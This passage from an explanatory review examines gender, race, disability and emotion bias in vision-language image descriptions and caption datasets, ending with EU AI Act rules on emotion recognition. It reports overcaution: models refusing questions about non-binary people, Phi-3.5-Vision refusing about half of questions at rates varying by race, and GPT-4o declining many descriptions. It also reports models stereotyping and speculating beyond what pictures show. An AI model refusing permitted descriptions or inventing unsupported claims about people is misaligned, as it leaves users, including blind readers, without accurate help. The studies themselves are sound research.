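| DOCCI features | No rule | Include as an attribute | No rule |
| ImageInWords guidelines | Don't guess; state gender for stereotyped jobs if clear | Describe | Describe the image's mood |
| GPIC prompts | No rule | Only if clearly visible | Neutral language in full sentences |
| LAION caption prompt | No rule | Describe | Leave out |
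| LAION judge prompt | No rule, but penalizes unsupported nationality | Must match the picture | Penalize if unsupported |

The judge had less influence than its instructions suggest, because it only helped choose between the captioning models, which never saw its detailed list. InternVL3-8B beat the other three, with win rates of 58% to 76%, and then captioned all 200 million people. The judge didn't check those captions. The win rates also combine accuracy, detail and fluency, so they don't show how often InternVL3-8B made an unsupported claim.

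Even so, the ten captions that Girrbach and colleagues published are fairly restrained. Seven use only "person" or "individual" for the subject, and three use "man" or "woman". None names a race, though one mentions "traditional Middle Eastern attire". One caption describes a person in a long striped garment on a "leisurely stroll", and another describes a cricketer's "focused posture". The researchers picked these examples, so the proportions may not hold for the other captions. The prompt may also have encouraged the neutral word, since it repeatedly uses the phrase "the highlighted person".

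### Fewer crime words, but still more for men

Girrbach and colleagues searched the new captions for the same crime words they had looked for in the original alt text. Only 0.1% to 0.3% of captions contained one, depending on the group, but in a corpus this large that is still roughly 200,000 to 600,000 captions.

Crime words appeared nearly three times as often in captions for men as for women, and twice as often for people labelled Middle Eastern as for those labelled White. So the imbalance persisted even though crime words were rare. We can't tell from these figures whether it shrank, because the alt text analysis compared each group's share of the matching pictures with its usual share, while this one compared rates per caption.

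As with the alt text, a crime word needn't reflect badly on the person. A caption that quotes a placard reading "Stop corruption" would count, for example. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the model stereotypes men. A better test would change only a person's apparent gender in a picture and see whether the captions change.

The new captions were much more positive than the alt text, but sentiment was still lower for men than for women, and lower for Middle Eastern people than for White people. The averages for Black and White people were about the same. Girrbach and colleagues point out that the model's post-training favours safe and helpful language, and that longer captions have more room for positive words.

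Length matters because of how VADER works. It adds up the ratings of the words in a text, with some adjustments, and converts the sum $s$ into a score between −1 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+15}}$$

One word rated +2 gives a score of about 0.46, and three such words give 0.84. A long caption with a few pleasant adjectives about a dress or a garden can therefore score higher than a short one without describing the person more favorably.

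### What longer captions add

Captions written with less restraint can mention more objects, including some that aren't in the image. In an earlier paper, *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (2024), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues compared COCO's human captions with three kinds of synthetic caption for the same images. The longest, from a method called ShareGPT4V that used OpenAI's GPT-4V, averaged 166 words and mentioned 62% of the labelled objects, compared with 43% for COCO's captions. But 21% of the ShareGPT4V captions mentioned at least one object that wasn't there.

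For one photograph, the human caption was "A girl is sitting at a table set with sandwiches and milk." The ShareGPT4V caption described a "cozy kitchen" where the girl seemed to be "savoring the flavors". It also described a man on a couch, with his presence suggesting "a family setting". Crowdworkers guessed at relationships too, but their COCO captions were usually too short to hold several guesses. The ShareGPT4V caption's tone resembles that of Be My AI, which also used a version of GPT-4.

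Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions have more gender bias. One of their measures tests how much more easily a classifier can guess a person's gender from synthetic captions than from human ones. Longer captions score worse on this measure partly because they contain more clues, such as a dress or a tie, so a museum description that avoids the word "woman" could also score badly. The study reports a near-perfect correlation between detail and bias, but it is based on only four sets of captions.

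Another of their results is harder to explain by length. COCO's captions mentioned handbags about equally often in pictures of men and women, but ShareGPT4V's mentioned them much more often in pictures of men. The model may have learned the human habit of mentioning what is unexpected, and applied it more strongly than COCO's writers did.

The study also covers retraining, which Girrbach and colleagues did not try with their captions. A captioning model mentioned absent objects in 21.5% of its captions when trained on ShareGPT4V's text, compared with 4.7% when trained on COCO. Gender error rates were similar, at 3.4% and 3.1%. Invented detail clearly carried over to the next model, but there is little sign that gender errors became more common.

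ShareGPT4V dates from 2023, and newer captioning models probably invent less. But its habits may persist, since one of the four models that captioned *MONET* in 2026 was ShareGPT4V-7B, which was trained on the GPT-4V captions. Another was InternVL3-8B, which also described the people in LAION-400M. The prompt for one dataset simply asked for a description, while the prompt for the other told the model to be objective. Running both prompts on the same photographs and counting gender words, racial terms and remarks on mood would show how far a prompt can override a model's habits. Training a new model on each set of captions would then show whether any restraint carries over.

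## How do models handle gender, race and other identities?

When a picture leaves someone's gender unclear, recent vision-language models usually write "person" but mostly answer "male" if they have to choose. Including a few human captions in the prompt can lead them to use gendered words again, and readers can often infer the person's gender from a description that doesn't state it.

### "Person" in a description, "male" in a guess

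For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji made more than 800 pictures of people at work in 15 occupations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The figures were faceless or obscured, and a human annotator removed any picture with visible signs of gender.

Four open-weight models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, responded to two prompts, including the open-ended "Describe what this person is doing." Two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 left gender out of almost every answer. A version of LLaVA mentioned it more often, calling 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners men, and 27% of the hairdressers women.

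The forced-choice prompt required a one-word guess, male or female. The table shows the percentage of "male" answers for nine of the occupations and the percentage of US workers in each occupation who are women.

| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
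| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Librarian | 85% | 63% | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

All four models guessed "male" for most babysitters, although 93% of American babysitters are women. Makeup artists were the only group for which every model mostly guessed "female". Three models did so for nurses and two for preschool teachers. No model made the opposite mistake of mostly guessing "female" for an occupation that men dominate.

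Occupational stereotypes explain part of this, because the models guessed "female" more often for nurses than for firefighters. But stereotypes don't explain why Qwen2-VL guessed "female" for 37% of the pilots and only 12% of the hairdressers, so something in the pictures probably mattered too.

The pictures are the main weakness of the experiment. A generated picture of a faceless hairdresser still shows a build, posture and haircut, and these may tend to be masculine. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite evidence that another generator mostly produces men when prompted for "a human". One annotator checked the pictures for obvious signs of gender, but might have missed this tendency. If most people also guessed "male" for the same hairdressers, the models would be interpreting the pictures much as people do. The researchers also tried real photographs, but only of construction workers and nurses,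 with ten per condition, and the nurse set included doctors.

A forced choice can also turn a slight preference into a near-unanimous answer, so the 97% doesn't measure confidence. The researchers use the forced question as a probe and don't expect users to ask it. They worry more about image search and screening software that use a model's internal vectors directly, without the careful wording of its answers.

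### Where the female association fades

A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a visual token, which changes as it passes through the model's layers. To examine these tokens, the researchers devised the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), which estimates whether a token is closer to words for women or words for men.

The researchers chose 21 words for each, such as "mother" and "father". They converted visual token $t$ at layer $\ell$ into a form that they could compare with the model's word vectors, and found the $k$ nearest words, with $k$ set to 20. The score is

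$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}_k(t,\ell)} g_i$$

where $\mathcal{N}_k(t,\ell)$ is the set of nearest words, and $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. If 14 of the 20 nearest words are female and six are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of tokens that lean most strongly in either direction.

The score behaves sensibly in simple cases, staying near zero for an empty kitchen and moving in the right direction when the researchers added a man or a woman. A pink hat also roughly halved the male lean for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female lean for nurses compared with blue ones. The models have evidently learned to associate pink clothing with women, even though a hat is weak evidence of its wearer's gender.

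For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male from the early layers to the last. For nurses and makeup artists, it leaned female, most strongly about three-quarters of the way through the layers, and then somewhat less. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean weakened sharply near the end and sometimes became male. The researchers conclude that the late layers suppress female associations but not male ones.

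There is good evidence that the middle layers of Qwen2-VL affect its guesses about gender. Removing a gender direction from the visual tokens at one middle layer reduced "female" guesses from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, with 20 pictures of each. This shows that the gender association influences the answer, but not that later layers suppress the association.

Another possibility is that the scale itself drifts. If the conversion to word vectors made every late-layer token look a little more male, male scores would grow and female scores would shrink, which is what the researchers found. They say they haven't directly tested how much LALS depends on the conversion. One result counts against a simple drift, because the female association grew stronger in the late layers when the model got the word "nurse" without a picture. But the conversion may work differently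 for words than for patches of a picture.

### Eight captions in the prompt

A model can also drop its neutral wording without a forced question. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia asked six models to describe COCO photographs in one sentence. Each photograph showed one person whose perceived gender was clear to annotators. The researchers then repeated the request with up to eight example photographs in the prompt, each with a COCO caption that contained a gendered word. The table shows how often five of the models named a gender when the examples were chosen at random.

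| Model | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision | 21% | 91% |
| InternVL3.5 | 55% | 93% |
| Idefics3 | 73% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL | 77% | 80% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 91% | 92% |

Phi-3.5-vision adopted COCO's conventions together. Its captions shrank from about 21 words to 10, and its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the crowdworkers' wording, nearly doubled. A developer who added examples only to raise that score would also get captions that name gender four times as often. Idefics3 hardly changed its style or its use of gendered words.

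When given no examples, four of these five models named gender more often for women than for men. InternVL3.5 named it for 60% of women and 49% of men. This fits the human habit of leaving gender out when it is the expected one, often using "person" to mean a man. The gap is only suggestive, because the photographs of women may also have had clearer gender cues.

The gender shown in the examples had little effect on gender errors in captions. Phi-3.5-vision got the gender wrong for 2.25% of women after eight captions about men, compared with 0.79% after eight about women. The effect was far larger when the models continued a phrase such as "The doctor and" with "his" or "her". For women in photographs of two people, the older Qwen-VL favored the wrong pronoun 85.5% of the time after examples about men, and 9.7% after examples about women. This test, like the question "male or female?", has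 no neutral answer. The examples made almost no difference in question answering, where the answer seldom needs a gendered word.

### What readers infer from "neutral" features

Most of the screen reader users Bennett and colleagues interviewed preferred concrete visual details to a guessed identity label. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, tested whether such details are gender-neutral.

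The GAPA dataset contains 316 physical attributes, such as "a chiseled jawline" and "an hourglass figure". A group of 304 raters in the United States scored, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had each attribute. Each rater judged an attribute for only one of the three, to discourage direct comparisons. For 53% of the attributes, one gender got significantly higher ratings than the others.

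The 53% figure depends heavily on which attributes the researchers included. Language models supplied 170 of them, six popular novels supplied 96, and people supplied 50. These people looked at pictures and mainly listed features that made them associate someone with a gender, so their list was bound to include gendered attributes. If raters linked one of those 50 attributes to men, they usually didn't link it to women (a correlation of −0.61). For attributes from novels, the correlation was +0.27, so raters often considered the same attribute likely for both. An ordinary description may therefore contain fewer gendered details than the 53% suggests.

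Even so, a few weak clues can add up. Suppose the alt text for the invented protest photograph says "A person with short grey hair, a square jaw and broad shoulders speaks into a microphone." A reader starts out thinking that the speaker is equally likely to be a man or a woman (leaving out non-binary people to keep the arithmetic short). After reading details $d_1$ to $d_n$, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{man}\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(\text{woman}\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}=\frac{P(\text{man})}{P(\text{woman})}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(d_i\mid\text{man})}{P(d_i\mid\text{woman})}$$

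if the details are independent. Say the reader expects to hear about short grey hair twice as often for men as for women, and about a square jaw or broad shoulders three times as often. These numbers are invented. The odds become 1 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 to 1, so the reader is about 95% sure that "a person" is a man. The true figure would be lower, because people with broad shoulders often have square jaws too. If the writer also mentions long earrings, which the reader expects six times as often for women, the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75%.

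The writer does not state a gender in either version, but the choice of details strongly affects what the reader believes. The reader will probably also imagine the speaker's age and race and, if the writer leaves out the wheelchair, picture someone standing.

Writers seem to choose details that fit a person's gender. Wan and colleagues trained a model to predict the human ratings and applied it to character descriptions in 100 older works of fiction. It predicted stronger associations with men for the details given about male characters, and with women for those about female characters. A vision-language model that learned from such descriptions could use different details for men and women without ever writing "man" or "woman".

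"Broad shoulders" is still not equivalent to "man". The raters judged each attribute in isolation and said what they thought other people would say, so the ratings partly reflect knowledge of stereotypes. A listener can also revise a guess about gender based on shoulders more easily than a belief based on being told the person's gender. But a rule that only bans identity labels will not produce gender-neutral descriptions.

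### Whose questions go unanswered

Wan and colleagues asked 16 language models the same questions, without pictures. The models partly matched the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, with an average correlation of 0.67, and GPT-OSS-20B was furthest away at 0.17. Most models avoided the ends of the scale. GPT-4o's correlations were 0.74 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.57 for non-binary people. The human raters also agreed with each other least about non-binary people.

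Some models rejected the question, mostly when it was about non-binary people. One response was that "non-binary people can have any eye shape, just like anyone else", which is equally true of women and men. Some models rejected the question by giving the lowest rating. Anyone who reads only the number would take it to mean that non-binary people are unlikely to have the attribute.

Refusals can also vary with the race of the person in a picture. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) audited six vision-language models using generated pictures of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people, with ten pictures per group. It asked the same ten questions about every picture, ten times each. Phi-3.5-Vision refused between 49% and 65% of the time, depending on the group, and Qwen2-VL between 35% and 51%. The other four models refused about 2% of the time or less.

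Most of the 0 to 65% range that the study's summary reports "across groups" is a difference between models. The differences between groups are smaller but would still matter to users. A user of Phi-3.5-Vision would get answers to about half the questions about the group it refused least, and to about a third of those about Asian people. With only ten pictures per group, the clothes or settings might explain part of the gap, but it persisted when Liao and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs, again ten per group.

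Phi-3.5-Vision also seldom named gender until it was given eight COCO captions as examples. Its caution seems to depend a lot on the form of the request. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that GPT's refusal rates in image editing also differed between requests that included the word "gay" and those that included "straight".

### Race, age and disability

There is less evidence about how models describe race than about how they describe gender. Liao and colleagues looked for answers that were unusually uniform and unlike those of other models. LLaVA-NeXT produced 84 of the 142 cases they flagged, some about brands such as McDonald's. For pictures of Black people, it linked facial symmetry and skin tone to personal qualities, while other models described clothing and setting. But the average score for unusual answers was almost the same for all five groups, from 0.30 to 0.32. The audit shows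 that LLaVA-NeXT readily draws conclusions from appearance, but it doesn't show that the model treats one race worse than the others.

*VISTA* compares six models with one another, so it can't detect a bias they all share. It also doesn't count how often a model names race when a user simply asks for a description. Girrbach and colleagues counted crime words in the captions they generated, which is closer to evidence of how models describe people by default, but their counts measure associations rather than the use of racial labels.

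The best evidence on age comes from a test of personality judgments. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested five small models with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person in a picture is polite. How likely the models were to answer yes varied with the person's age, gender, race and skin tone. Politeness isn't visible in a portrait, so a good answer would be that the picture doesn't show it. The test provides little evidence about whether a model would call a grey-haired stranger "elderly" without being asked to judge them.

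The largest of these studies on disability, *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026), tested 15 models on 200 generated pictures of people in everyday scenes. Each model described the person in each picture, then did so again with the added information that the person might have a disability. Repeating this for nine kinds of disability gave 1,800 pairs of descriptions per model.

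In the study's illustrative example, two prompts produce different descriptions of the same picture. The plain request produces a description of a person working at a computer in a tidy, calm office. When the prompt mentions a possible mental health disorder, the person is described as "withdrawn and tense" and the lighting as possibly reflecting "emotional strain".

A language model compared the two texts and judged whether the second contained more speculation. It found this in 94% of pairs for Gemma 3 4B, 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o also partly or wholly declined to describe the person in 42% of cases, compared with 0.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Open stereotyping was much rarer, at no more than about 10% for any model.

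The prompt invites speculation because it tells the model to consider a disability that nothing in the picture shows. But a user might well write something similar. A blind person could mention their brother's depression and then ask what he is doing in a photograph. If the model replies that he looks withdrawn, the user may mistake an inference from their own words for something visible in the photograph. The study doesn't test images in which a disability is visible, so it doesn't show how models would describe the speaker in the wheelchair.

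### Before and after post-training

Two of these studies compared models before and after instruction tuning, which helps separate what post-training added from what was already there. Marin-Llobet and colleagues repeated their layer analysis on the untuned version of Qwen2-VL. The female associations still peaked in the middle layers and faded near the end, though less sharply, so tuning seems to have strengthened the pattern without creating it.

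That doesn't show that the pattern comes from human captions, because a vision-language model also learns from ordinary text, and often from synthetic captions, before instruction tuning. Copying captions about babysitters also wouldn't obviously lead a model to guess that a babysitter is male. Human captions of people whose faces are hidden may matter most. If writers usually put "man" when they couldn't tell, a model could learn to do the same whatever the person's job. Researchers could check this by counting the gendered words in those captions.

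The evidence strongly suggests that the refusals come from post-training. Wan and colleagues found that the open models that objected to questions about non-binary people were instruction-tuned, while the untuned versions of the same models almost never objected. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also objected often, but it has no public untuned version to compare.

Tuning had less effect on which attributes the models linked to which gender. For non-binary people, the typical error in Qwen2.5-14B's ratings fell from 1.55 points to 0.77, but the correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.56. The tuned model used the scale more like people do, but didn't get better at ranking the attributes. Mistral 7B did get better at ranking them. All of these tests were text-only, so the results may not carry over to pictures.

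Marin-Llobet and colleagues credit the neutral "person" to post-training, but they report open-ended answers only from tuned models, so the cause is uncertain. Their prompt, "Describe what this person is doing", also contains the word, and a model can simply repeat it. Xiang and colleagues asked models to describe "the image", which doesn't suggest a word for the person, and most of their models named a gender in more than half the captions. But their photographs showed gender clearly, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Giving the obscured figures to tuned and untuned versions of one model, with a prompt that avoids "person", would show how much of the neutrality comes from tuning.

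Panda and colleagues report that fine-tuning on preferred descriptions substantially reduced models' speculation about people with disabilities, as did more specific prompts.

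## When do models infer emotion and intent?

Suppose a photograph shows a woman smiling at a man across a restaurant table, with one hand in her coat pocket. A model could describe her as smiling, happy, relieved or about to propose, and each description needs more evidence than the one before.

| Description | What it claims | Evidence it needs beyond the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Her face has a certain shape | None, if the face is clear |
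| Happy | She has a certain feeling now | Her own word, or knowledge of the occasion and of how she usually smiles |
| Relieved | She was worried and no longer is | What happened earlier, such as a long search for a lost ring |
| About to propose | She has a plan and will carry it out | The ring, what she told her friends, or the next five minutes |

Even "smiling" involves some interpretation. Psychologists who want to avoid interpretation use the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks expressions into movements such as "cheek raiser" and "lip corner puller". Few readers would want those terms in alt text, and "smiling" is close enough to what the picture shows to count as observable.

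Calling a woman in a photograph "happy" is an inference, and it is ungrounded if the model has only her face to go on, though it may well be correct. Better image recognition won't settle whether she is relieved or about to propose, because the photograph doesn't show the evidence. Accompanying text can supply that evidence, so a proposal is a sensible guess if the photograph comes from an album called "The night she asked him".

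COCO's ban on describing the past or future rules out "about to propose" but not "happy". It probably doesn't rule out "relieved" either, although that word implies an earlier worry.

### Corpora that ask for guesses

Other datasets include the inferences that COCO excludes. *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a set of 290,000 multiple-choice questions about 110,000 film stills. Paid workers wrote each question, its correct answer and a reason for the answer. The instructions encouraged questions about higher-level actions and discouraged ones like "What is person1 wearing?" One question is why a diner is pointing at another diner while looking at the server, and the correct answer is that he is telling the server who ordered the pancakes.

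*VisualCOMET* (2020) reused 59,356 of these stills. Its workers described what someone was doing, what that person intended, what had probably happened before and what would probably happen next. The developers wanted to avoid "low-level events like standing, sitting, looking", the kind a museum's description would include.

*The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes* (Hessel, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) mostly used ordinary Flickr photographs. Workers marked a clue in the image and wrote what it suggested, and the instructions encouraged them to think beyond the literal scene. In the resulting corpus, Sherlock, similar clues can lead to very different inferences. One worker inferred from name tags that the people wearing them didn't know each other, while another inferred from a name tag that "she works here".

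A fourth corpus was meant for blind readers. Gella and Mitchell interviewed potential users and then explicitly asked crowdworkers to write about the emotional content of images, according to *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, 2020). They had not released the corpus by 2020, and van Miltenburg does not give its size.

| Corpus | Size | What workers saw | Instructions on feelings, intentions and events |
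|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | About 1 million captions | A photograph | No past or future events, and nothing a person might say |
| VCR | 290,000 questions on 110,000 stills | A film still and text about the clip | Ask about higher-level actions; avoid unlikely answers |
| VisualCOMET | 295,080 intentions and about 1.17 million earlier or later events, on 59,356 stills | A film still, then short clips from before and after it | State intentions and what comes before and after |
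| Sherlock | 363,000 pairs of clue and inference on 103,000 images | A photograph or film still | Go beyond the literal scene, within real-world expectations |
| Gella and Mitchell's corpus | Unknown | Images | Describe emotional content |

The table's third column matters because some workers had evidence that a model doesn't get. VisualCOMET's workers watched a clip of what happened next before describing it. The developers later showed other people only the still and asked whether each statement was likely. They accepted 84.5% of the human-written intentions and 76.0% of the later events. So about a quarter of the later events looked unlikely from the picture alone, even though their writers had seen the clip. A model that learns to produce such statements from stills learns to make claims without the evidence behind them, as it does when it learns from news captions.

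VCR has a milder version of this problem. It uses film scenes chosen because people can understand them "without additional context", but workers still received text about the clip to help with questions about what would happen next. It also filters out stills in which nothing interesting is happening. A still of someone sitting alone at a laptop would rarely pass, so a model trained on VCR could learn to infer a plot from every picture.

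Early in the VCR project, some workers wrote detailed stories that had little to do with the image. The developers responded by making workers rate each answer as likely (above 75%), possible (25% to 75%) or unlikely. The ratings discouraged these stories but never became part of the task, so a model trained on the questions doesn't learn how likely the workers thought each answer was.

Sherlock's workers also rated their confidence, calling 31% of their inferences definite, 51% likely and 18% possible. Hessel and colleagues say they don't endorse particular inferences and advise against using the corpus in products that might spread its biases. In a sample of 250 pairs, only seven inferences were directly about characteristics such as gender or nationality. But workers often included a perceived gender in phrases like "she is running".

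### Can anyone read emotion from a face?

Psychologists disagree about whether we can infer "happy" from "smiling". *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for the "common view" that particular facial movements signal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For a scowl to be a dependable sign of anger, people would have to scowl most of the time when they are angry (reliability) and only rarely when they aren't (specificity).

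The review found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the link is weak. It found little evidence that scowling is specific to anger, since people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. The review concludes that "it is not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile".

A later study of actors, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, cites an analysis of 76 experiments with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected facial configuration appeared in about 22% of the emotional episodes. The chance that a scowling stranger is angry also depends on how common anger is in that setting and how often other people scowl:

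$$P(\text{angry}\mid\text{scowl})=\frac{P(\text{scowl}\mid\text{angry})\,P(\text{angry})}{P(\text{scowl}\mid\text{angry})\,P(\text{angry})+P(\text{scowl}\mid\text{not angry})\,P(\text{not angry})}$$

Suppose that 22% of angry people scowl, and that 5% of other people scowl because of bright sun or hard thinking. If 5% of the people on a street are angry, a scowling person there has a 19% chance of being angry. If 40% of the people at a protest are angry, the chance rises to 75%. Apart from the 22%, these numbers are invented, but they show how much the interpretation of a scowl can depend on how angry protesters are expected to be. If a model has learned to associate anger with some groups more than others, that association will affect how it interprets their faces too.

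Barrett and colleagues also argue that the usual experiments exaggerate how well people recognise emotions. Participants agree far more when they match a face to one of a few emotion words than when they describe it freely. In a free-labelling test, 44% of Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania described smiling faces as happy and 65% described scowling faces as angry, but they often used "anger" for frowning and gasping faces too. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently took a wide-eyed, gasping face, supposedly a sign of fear, as a threat.

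When some participants in early studies gave answers such as "she is just looking", the experimenters asked them for an emotion word. A forced-choice prompt that lists six emotions and no "can't tell" option similarly pushes a model to name an emotion.

Other studies have found more consistency in what facial expressions mean and when they occur. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) used machine learning to link expressions in natural behaviour to settings such as weddings and sporting competitions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* examined people's reports of their own feelings and 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 emotional videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial expressions predicted at least 12 dimensions of the reported feelings, "despite massive individual differences". *Deep learning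 reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had similar meanings across cultures, including joy, concentration and triumph.

The disagreement is partly about method. According to *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, Cowen and Keltner had earlier started with a list of 34 emotions, gathered videos meant to induce them, and asked viewers which of the 34 they felt. Barrett and colleagues have objected that the statistical technique used on these answers tends to recover the categories the researchers started with. A blog post, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, criticizes experiments on Barrett's side that ask people to sort photographs of faces into piles. (Ekman is the psychologist best known for the common view.) Participants who don't sort by emotion may just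 not see it as the natural way to sort photographs, even if the expressions do have a shared meaning.

This dispute matters less for captions than it first appears. A pattern across 45,231 reactions can be real and still be a poor guide to how one woman feels in one photograph, especially since the reactions unfolded over time and the photograph shows a single moment. Barrett and colleagues do accept that faces carry useful information. But if viewers in different countries agree about what an expression means, their agreement supports "looks happy" more than "is happy", because perceived emotion, like perceived gender, can differ from what the person would report.

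Faces in film stills don't reliably show emotion either, though actors want viewers to understand them. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* reports that in the actors study, which Barrett co-wrote, actors portrayed the same emotion with a variety of facial expressions, and similar expressions didn't reliably go with the same emotion. VCR's workers probably needed the rest of the scene to tell what a character felt.

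### How models use faces, scenes and stories

Tests of models on "emotion" measure different things. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) has models predict how an image makes its viewers feel. The prompt defines an emotion, and the model responds with a rating on a numerical scale. Some versions of the prompt also include the viewer's age, gender and country, or how strongly the viewer felt the emotion beforehand. A picture of a smiling child in a hospital bed could make many viewers sad, so a model could predict their ratings well without being able to infer the child's mood.

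Test format also matters. *MVEI & EmObserver* (2026) has models judge statements about emotion, and *InsightVQA* (2026) uses questions. These formats can show whether a model recognises a plausible interpretation that someone else has raised, but not how often it would mention an emotion when a user simply asks for a description.

*Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) tested how a model combines a person's face with its context. The people in its images were playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with or betray the other. The outcome is useful context because a player whose partner has just betrayed them is unlikely to be pleased, even if their face shows no emotion.

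GPT-4o mini estimated how positive or negative the players' emotions were. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.584 with human ratings when it considered both face and context, and 0.680 when it also considered how expressive the face was. The improvement makes sense if a blank face is weak evidence of how a player feels and the model should then rely more on the game. But even the better method accounted for only 46% of the variation in the ratings (the square of the correlation), up from 34%, and GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024.

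A scene can also mislead a model. *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (2026) points out that CLIP can represent the general scene but doesn't explicitly show an emotion classifier whom a person is facing or which object they are using. Such a system could easily attribute wedding guests' joy to a tired waiter. Context supplied by the user has similar risks, as Panda and colleagues found when their prompts mentioned a possible disability.

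VisualCOMET's experiments show that intentions depend even more on context. The paper trained several versions of one model with different inputs, then showed people only the picture and asked them whether the model's statements were likely.

| Source of the statements | Intentions judged likely | Later events judged likely |
|---|---|---|
| Model given only the picture | 36.8% | 34.8% |
| Model given a human description of the event and place | 52.6% | 42.9% |
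| Model given the picture and the description | 63.5% | 56.0% |
| Human workers | 84.5% | 76.0% |

A written description helped the model more than the picture did, presumably because the worker who wrote it had already interpreted much of the scene. With only one of the two inputs, the model often predicted what people usually do. For example, one still shows a woman at an outdoor party whom a worker described as alone and feeling awkward. Given only the picture, the model predicted typical party activities such as dancing. Given both, it suggested she might go back to her car and drive away.

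The model was built on GPT-2, so current models would almost certainly do much better, but they are also limited by what a still image shows. If people looking at the image reject a quarter of the later events that human workers wrote, a better model should learn to make fewer such claims.

VCR's results also suggest that much of the models' accuracy comes from background knowledge. BERT, a text-only model, chose the right answer 53.9% of the time without seeing the image, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best vision-language model in the original study scored 65.1%, and people scored 91.0%. People chose from four answers, so their score is weak evidence of how often they would have thought of the right one unprompted.

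Sherlock has a test closer to everyday uncertainty, in which people rate how plausible several inferences about the same image are. On a scale where guessing scores about 0, people's agreement with each other was only 42.3, and the best model's agreement with them was 27.1. People disagree so much that a model can't do much better than this by imitating their judgments.

Inferring social relations also depends on culture. *Broaden the Vision* (2021) extended VCR with film scenes from different parts of the world and questions such as "What is the relationship between [person1] and [person2]?" Models trained on the original VCR did worse on scenes from East Asia, South Asia and Africa than on Western ones, and the gap was larger for scenes such as weddings and religious activities. If a model has mostly learned that brides wear white, it may not identify a woman in red as the bride, and will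 then probably misjudge everyone else's relationship to her. Flickr30K's workers also guessed at relationships when they called an older woman a grandmother.

### Where EU law draws the line

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to apply the bans in the European Union's AI Act. According to Biometric Update's summary, *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, the guidelines do not count identifying that a person is smiling as emotion recognition, but they do count inferring from the smile that the person is happy.

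Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains. The ban covers selling such systems and putting them into service for that purpose, as well as using them. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons.

The law firm CMS lists examples in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

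| Use | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition | Yes |
| An employer uses emotion recognition in recruitment | Yes |
| A school or university uses it in admission tests | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' emotions by voice | No |
| A system infers emotions from written text alone | No |
| A system detects fatigue in pilots to prevent accidents | No |

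The ban doesn't cover fatigue or pain because the guidelines treat them as physical states. It also doesn't cover inferences from written text, because it applies to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice.

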